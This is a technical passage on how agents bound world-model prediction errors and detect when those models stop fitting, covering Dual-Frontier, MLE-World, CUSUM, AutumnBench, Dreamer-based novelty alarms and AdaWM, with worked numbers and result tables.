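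A planner also tends to select overrated plans. In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans, a bound of 1.64 standard deviations covers the error for 90% of the plans, but it covers the error for the plan with the highest estimate only 0.6% of the time. The agent can correct for this by calibrating the bound on chosen plans. It runs the planner on 99 earlier tasks, carries out the chosen plan in each and records the error. A bound set from these errors applies to the plan chosen for the next task, as long as the model, the planner and the mix of tasks stay the same.

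### Comparing the error with what is at stake

An agent needs less accuracy when one action is much better than another. Dual-Frontier, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, compares a new action with the one the agent would otherwise take, and calculates

T = S − B − ξ

S is the predicted advantage of the new action, B is the bound on the model's error in that advantage, and ξ allows for the error from estimating S with a limited number of simulations. The agent takes the new action only if T is positive. Since B bounds the error in the difference between two actions, an error that affects both equally cancels out.

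Suppose a new action has a predicted advantage of S = 0.30, with an error bound of B = 0.22 and ξ = 0.05. Then T = S − B − ξ = 0.03, which is positive, so the agent takes the new action. If B were 0.28, T would be −0.03 and the agent would keep its usual action. An action with S = 0.60 and B = 0.58 would also be rejected, because T would again be −0.03. A rejected action may still be better than the usual one, so Dual-Frontier can collect more evidence about it if S is larger than ξ.

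If B fails with probability at most α and ξ with probability at most δ, the probability that the agent accepts an action that is not an improvement is at most α + δ. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15% of all decisions, not 15% of accepted actions. If the agent accepts only 20% of the proposed actions, up to three quarters of those it accepts could fail to improve the outcome without violating the guarantee.

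In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every action with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.10% of cases, and Dual-Frontier cut this to 0.30%. In worlds this small, the agent can also avoid the selection problem by sampling every action in every state, which gives a bound that holds for any plan it later picks. But according to Zhu and colleagues' formula, limiting the error in every transition to 0.01 with 90% confidence would take about 95,000 samples for each of the 64 state-action pairs, or roughly 6 million in total.

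They then tested the rule on three tool-use benchmarks, in which a language model has to call software functions with the right arguments. The agent proposed a call, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to predict how environments respond, proposed a replacement and predicted its consequences. They applied each rule to the same replacement to decide whether to accept it. The figures are average success rates.

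| When the agent accepts the replacement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.46% | 73.95% |
| Always | 50.81% | 50.66% |
| When the world model is confident | 68.70% | 72.51% |
| When repeated predictions agree | 80.05% | 80.96% |
| When the predicted risk is low | 75.60% | 76.57% |
| When S is positive | 84.57% | 85.76% |
| When S − B − ξ is positive (Dual-Frontier) | 91.62% | 92.03% |

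Always trusting the world model was worse than ignoring it. Most of the improvement came from simply comparing the two calls. Requiring only a positive S raised Llama's success by 21 points, and allowing for the errors added another 7.

The calibration data limit how far these results generalize. Zhu and colleagues calibrated B on a labelled 20% of each benchmark's requests and tested it on the other 80%. This split made the calibration and test requests alike, as exchangeability requires, but an agent with unfamiliar tools wouldn't have such labels. The rules based on confidence, agreement and risk used fixed thresholds, so some of Dual-Frontier's lead over them may come from having labelled examples.

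The paper is still under review, and one of its tables may contain the wrong numbers. The table lists a "selective risk", meant to measure the harm among accepted replacements, of 33.66% and 41.82% for Llama on two of the benchmarks. These figures exactly match Dual-Frontier's gains in success over the agent alone, and there is no obvious reason why a measure of harm should equal a gain in success.

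### Running the program when confidence is low

Some agents can get the real result instead of trusting a prediction. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. The paper's world model, a language model with 4 billion parameters, learned from 497,056 earlier runs to predict what a program will print, including error messages and its final score. Another language model judged whether predicted outputs matched the real ones on 1,700 held-out programs. The world model's predictions matched 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training.

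The first token of each prediction states whether the program will finish normally or which type of error will stop it. The probability of the most likely first token is the confidence score, so the score needs no extra computation. It measures confidence only in the type of outcome, but predictions of the full output and of the final score were also more accurate when confidence was higher.

After the agent picks a program, it runs the program if its confidence in the predicted result is below a threshold. The threshold is only 0.50 for predicted successes, because those runs take the longest. For predicted failures, it is 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent searches for programs. This threshold is higher because a failing program usually crashes within seconds. Regardless of confidence, the agent always runs a program that it predicts will beat its best score so far, and never runs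 one that it predicts will exceed the time limit.

The confidence rule cut real running time by 30–40% across five search methods. The agents' average position on competition leaderboards changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, and only one of the five changes was clearly larger than its uncertainty. In a separate test with one search method, the rule used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random, with a similar final result, so the saving didn't come just from running fewer programs.

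One of the search methods also favours programs with low confidence, by adding a bonus proportional to 1 minus the confidence score. In a comparison that changed only this bonus, the average percentile was 45.4 with it and 38.6 without it. This agent can risk trying low-confidence programs because a bad program wastes only time, and the agent submits only programs that it has actually run. An agent whose mistakes cause lasting damage has more reason to subtract a penalty, as MOPO does.

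All 17 tasks in the main test also appeared in the training data, though the test programs did not. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of training, the match rate was 53.3%, still above the best larger model's 42.1%. If accuracy falls further than the confidence score on a new task, an agent using the same thresholds will skip runs it needs.

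## Noticing during use that the model has stopped fitting

An error estimate is based on past outcomes, and the world can change afterwards. A robot's wheel may wear down, or someone may rehang a door to open the other way. Even a conformal bound holds only while new errors resemble the old ones. An agent can notice such changes if it keeps comparing predictions with outcomes as it acts. In a deterministic game, one wrongly predicted frame proves that the model is wrong, so Rodionov's plan executor stops when it finds one. When outcomes are partly random, even a good model makes some errors, so the agent has to judge whether they have become too regular or too frequent.

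### Patterns in the errors

Engineers in system identification, the field that fits models to measurements of machines, look for patterns in what a model leaves unexplained. Lennart Ljung's textbook *System Identification* sets out the standard tests. They use the residual, which is the observation minus the prediction:

eₜ = oₜ − ôₜ

A sound model has already used everything in the past that helps to predict the next observation. Its residuals should therefore show no pattern over time and no dependence on past actions. To test for a pattern over time, the agent measures how closely each residual follows the one k steps earlier. If the residuals average zero, the correlation is

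r(k) = Σ eₜeₜ₋ₖ / Σ eₜ²

For N residuals without a pattern, r(k) lies within ±1.96/√N about 95% of the time. With 400 residuals, the limits are ±0.098.

Suppose a robot vacuum predicts its position after each step and is typically 3 mm off. The pattern of its errors can reveal problems that their average size doesn't. If the correlation between consecutive errors, r(1), is 0.4, an error in one direction tends to follow another in the same direction, perhaps because the vacuum is on a carpet that the model doesn't include. If the errors also correlate with the speed command from two steps earlier, the motors may respond more slowly than the model assumes.

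Prediction errors can correlate with an agent's later actions even when the model fits, because the agent often adjusts its next action to make up for an error. Only correlations with earlier actions are evidence against the model. Errors in overlapping multi-step predictions also correlate with each other, even for a perfect model, because the same random events affect several of them, so the tests apply to one-step predictions.

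Each test examines one batch of errors, and the chance of a false alarm grows as the agent repeats the test on new batches. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and the agent runs it on a new batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days is about 95%.

### Counting misses one at a time

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a sequential test, which allows a check after every step. Suppose a model got 2% of its held-out predictions wrong, and the agent wants to know whether the miss rate has risen to 10%. After each step, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is at 10% than at 2%:

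miss: ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.609

hit: ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085

The running total is the log likelihood ratio. The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.6, which is ln 100, because the record is then 100 times as likely at 10% as at 2%. If the true rate is still 2%, the likelihood ratio has an average of 1 after any number of steps (each step multiplies the average by 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1), so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the agent continues.

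Three misses in a row add up to 4.83, which is over the limit of 4.6 and triggers the alarm. If the true miss rate is 10%, the total rises by 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.085 = 0.084 per step on average, so it reaches the limit in roughly 55 steps. The actual average delay is slightly longer because the last miss usually takes the total past the limit.

The 1% limit depends on the starting assumptions. If the model's miss rate was really 4% all along, the chance of a false alarm could be nearly 30%. The test also assumes that misses are independent, but a single difficult corner could easily produce three in a row.

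### Catching a change that comes later

The sequential test counts from a fixed starting point, but a model may work well for months before it fails. At a miss rate of 2%, the total falls by 0.051 per step, so after 1,000 steps it is around −51. If the miss rate then jumps to 10%, the total takes about 660 steps to reach 4.6, because the earlier accurate predictions left it so far below zero.

In 1954, E. S. Page published a method that avoids this, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). It never lets the total fall below zero:

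new total = max(0, old total + latest increment)

A miss raises the total from 0 to 1.609, and 19 hits in a row bring it back to 0. The test in effect restarts whenever no evidence for a change remains. With the same limit of 4.6, it detects a jump to 10% in about 50 steps, whether the jump happens on day 1 or day 100.

In return, the agent gives up the 1% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm. A test that restarts forever will eventually raise one, so CUSUM guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, with an alarm limit of h, a sound model runs for an average of at least eʰ steps before a false alarm. For h = 4.6, that minimum is about 100 steps, though the actual average in this example is about 3,400. Raising h to 9.2 guarantees an average of about 10,000 steps but roughly doubles the time to detect a real change. To have equally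 few false alarms a year, an agent that takes a million steps a year needs a much higher limit than one that takes a thousand.

### Change detection in AutumnBench

Language-model agents have no such test built in and must notice changes by reasoning about what they see. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this with AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds. An agent first explores a world without reward and can reset it at will. In the change-detection task, it then acts in a version of that world in which one rule changes at some point, and must name the first frame that shows the change.

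The right frame is the first that would have been impossible under the old rules, so an agent with a perfect model would need only one mismatch, and no statistics, to identify it. The agent scores 1 for naming that frame or the one just before it, partial credit for a later frame, and 0 for any earlier frame. Two other tasks test the same knowledge by having the agent fill in a hidden part of a frame or reach a goal.

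| Model | Change detection | Hidden part of a frame | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

People scored 90.2% across the three tasks combined. The comparison somewhat favors people, because their score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. Even so, the gap between people and models is very large. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the six models, was clearly the best at predicting and planning but no better than o3 at noticing a change. Stronger models have come out since, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

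The change-detection scores are even weaker than they look, because the published formula gives about 20% to an extremely late answer. An agent that always triggered the change and named a frame long afterwards would roughly match the best models. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 9.5%, so on more than half of the problems it must have named a frame before the change or given no valid answer.

Warrier and colleagues found that when people explored, they tended to repeat much of their previous action sequence after a reset, which lets them see the effect of one variation. The models did this far less. In the hidden-frame task, the models often kept to the rules they had learned, even after recognizing that new observations contradicted them.

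The paper also describes how an agent with a probabilistic model could detect a change. It would raise an alarm when

−ln P̂(observation) > κ × (the average value of −ln P̂ that the model expects)

where the developer tunes κ on held-out data. This allows for noise, but one step is often too little evidence. For a door that opens 70% of the time, a failure has a surprise of 1.204 nats, twice the expected 0.611. For a door that opens 99% of the time, a failure has a surprise 82 times the expected value. With κ = 10, a perfect model would therefore cause a false alarm on one attempt in 100 at the second door and never detect a change at the first.

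### Alarms from a neural world model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built an alarm from the parts of a Dreamer model, with no threshold to tune. At each step, the model forms a code from its memory and the new observation. They measure how far three other distributions are from this code, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

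- A is the distance from the model's normal forecast, which uses its memory but not the new observation.
- B is the distance from a forecast made with an empty memory.
- C is the distance from a code made with the new observation but an empty memory.

The alarm sounds when A > B − C. The right-hand side measures how much the observation helps a model that has no memory. In familiar conditions, the normal forecast is good and A is small. For example, if A is 2, B is 30 and C is 10, then A is below B − C, which is 20, and the agent continues. If lava appears where there was floor, the values might become 25, 32 and 15. The alarm then sounds because A exceeds B − C, which is now 17.

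The agents trained in normal versions of Atari games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and were then moved to altered versions. The main comparison was with RIQN, an earlier detector in which an ensemble predicts each feature of the observation and CUSUM runs on the errors. The delay is the average number of steps between the first visible sign of a change and the alarm. The AUC is the chance that a changed step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

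| Change | Delay, new method | AUC, new method | Delay, RIQN | AUC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible (Freeway) | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Monkeys disabled (Kangaroo) | 0.96 | 0.99 or more | 93.1 | 0.710 |
| One arm disabled (Boxing) | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Less damping (four-legged robot) | 89.8 | 0.512 | 94.3 | 0.426 |

The new method quickly detected most changes that were obvious on the screen. It could hardly detect a change in the four-legged robot's damping, which alters how the robot moves but not how it looks, possibly because the method evaluates each step separately. A small change in physics may show up only when errors accumulate over many steps.

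RIQN sometimes detected changes faster than the new method. When the damping changed in a pole-balancing task, RIQN took about 2 to 5 steps and the new method took 20 to 25. But RIQN's false alarm rate in that task was as high as 68%, so many of its fast detections may have been luck. It runs CUSUM on every feature separately, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. The new method's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. If that rate is per step, it could still mean a false alarm every 100 steps. The method also has no guarantee like CUSUM's.

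All of these changes were made in simulators. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that real-world tests are often infeasible, so the results give little evidence of how well a deployed robot's monitor would work with dirty lenses and worn parts. Such detectors can also be used in the planner. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) reports significant benefits for planning with a world model, but leaves open how they depend on the model's quality.

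### Why a monitor can stay silent

A low error during use doesn't prove that the model still fits.

**The agent never visits the changed part.** Two of Sutton's three Dyna agents missed the new shortcut for this reason. In AutumnBench, an agent that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but in two of the 43 worlds it never did. This may partly explain why even an agent with the true program of each world, which looked for changes by taking random actions, did significantly worse than people. An agent can reduce the risk by occasionally retesting old predictions, especially those its current plan relies on.

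**A rare failure barely changes the overall miss rate.** Suppose a robot presses a lift button on one step in 200, at random times, and the button stops working. The robot's overall miss rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%. The CUSUM test above would take about 1,600 steps on average to raise an alarm, and that alarm would be hard to tell from a false one, since false alarms come every 3,400 steps on average. A separate test for the button would raise the alarm after three presses, or about 600 steps. But every additional test can cause false alarms. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% with ten tests, each starting once and running without restarts, the limit has to rise from ln 100 to ln 1,000 = 6.9.

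**The agent refits the model too fast.** Suppose wear makes a robot fall 2 mm shorter per metre each day, and the robot refits its model every night. Ordinary noise can hide an error that small each day. After 100 days, the robot is falling 20 cm short per metre and no test has detected the change. The refitted model may still be good enough for planning, but the robot gets no warning that a part is wearing out. A frozen copy of the first model would show the whole 20 cm. The frozen model's errors also grow when the policy moves to new situations, as in the ScienceWorld experiment, so the robot should compare the two models on the same familiar route. Patching every mismatch in a program model as a special case can hide a change in the same way.

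A model can predict its data accurately even when the sensors or logs are wrong. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty corridor, a model that uses recent frames will predict that nothing changes, and every new frame will match. A log can mislead in the same way if the software crashes when an action fails, so that only successful actions are recorded. To detect these faults, the agent needs evidence from a separate source, such as a wheel counter that shows movement while the image stays still, or a count of commands sent to compare with the number of transitions recorded.

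### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that predictions and observations disagree, but not why. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable for the cup, or the arm may have moved too late. The failed grasp looks the same in each case, so the robot needs evidence from the separate components to identify the cause.

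A useful first test is to return to a familiar situation and repeat an action whose outcome the model used to predict well. If the prediction is right again, the alarm probably came from noise or an unfamiliar situation. If it is wrong, the dynamics or the sensors have probably changed, and a second sensor can help tell which.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Over many repeats, outcomes vary as often as the model predicts | Keep the model and restart the test |
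| Changed dynamics | Predictions that used to be right are now consistently wrong | Replace the old data on the affected actions, refit and replan |
| Unfamiliar region | Old predictions are still right, but the record has nothing similar to the new situation | Collect data there and keep the old data |
| Faulty perception | Two sensors disagree, or errors appear in unrelated actions at once | Stop or switch sensors, and keep the faulty records out of training |

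The wrong response to an alarm can make the model worse. Suppose a door opened all 300 times the agent pushed it, and then someone rehangs it so that pushing never works. If the agent treats this as a situation it hasn't seen before and adds 30 failed pushes to the old record, the refitted model will still give pushing a 91% chance of success. If a dirty camera caused the alarm instead, refitting would change the model to match the faulty images even though the world is the same.

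Zollicoffer and colleagues show that an unfamiliar region can easily set off an alarm meant to detect change. They trained an agent to walk from left to right through a door, so it rarely saw the door from the other side. They then disabled the goal and counted only interactions with the fake goal as real changes. The alarm often sounded when the agent saw the back of the door, which had been there all along, and its accuracy was 49%. When they trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. The first alarm correctly detected that the model didn't fit there, but it would have misled an operator looking for a change in the world.

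The planner or policy can also be at fault. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWM*, tested a method that decides whether to update the world model or the policy when a simulated car meets a new driving task. At each update, AdaWM compares two mismatches:

if (mismatch of the dynamics) > C × (mismatch of the policy), update the model; otherwise, update the policy

Both mismatches are estimated distances between probability distributions. The developer chooses C. The researchers trained a model and policy for 12 hours on right turns in moderate traffic, then gave each method one hour to adapt. The table shows how often the car reached its goal without a collision.

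| New task | No update | Policy only | Model only | Alternating | AdaWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40% | 72% | 60% | 52% | 82% |
| Right turn, dense traffic, another town | 32% | 63% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28% | 61% | 68% | 60% | 72% |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35% | 61% | 63% | 58% | 70% |

Updating only the policy worked better on the first two tasks, but updating only the model worked better on left turns, where other cars approach from different directions. Updating one part could increase the mismatch in the other, so the agent has to repeat the diagnosis as it adapts.

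AdaWM beat the best fixed response by 3 to 10 percentage points, but this lead depends on C. The results in the table match those for C = 5. With C = 2 or C = 50, AdaWM did no better than the best fixed response on any of the four tasks. A developer who had to choose C before seeing the new task might therefore gain nothing.

AdaWM's theory uses the distance between the old policy and the best policy for the new task, which the agent doesn't know. The algorithm instead measures policy mismatch as how far the current policy has moved from the old one. A policy that hasn't changed therefore has a mismatch of zero, however badly it suits the new task. The algorithm also chooses only between updating the model and updating the policy, so it would update one of them even if a faulty sensor caused the errors.
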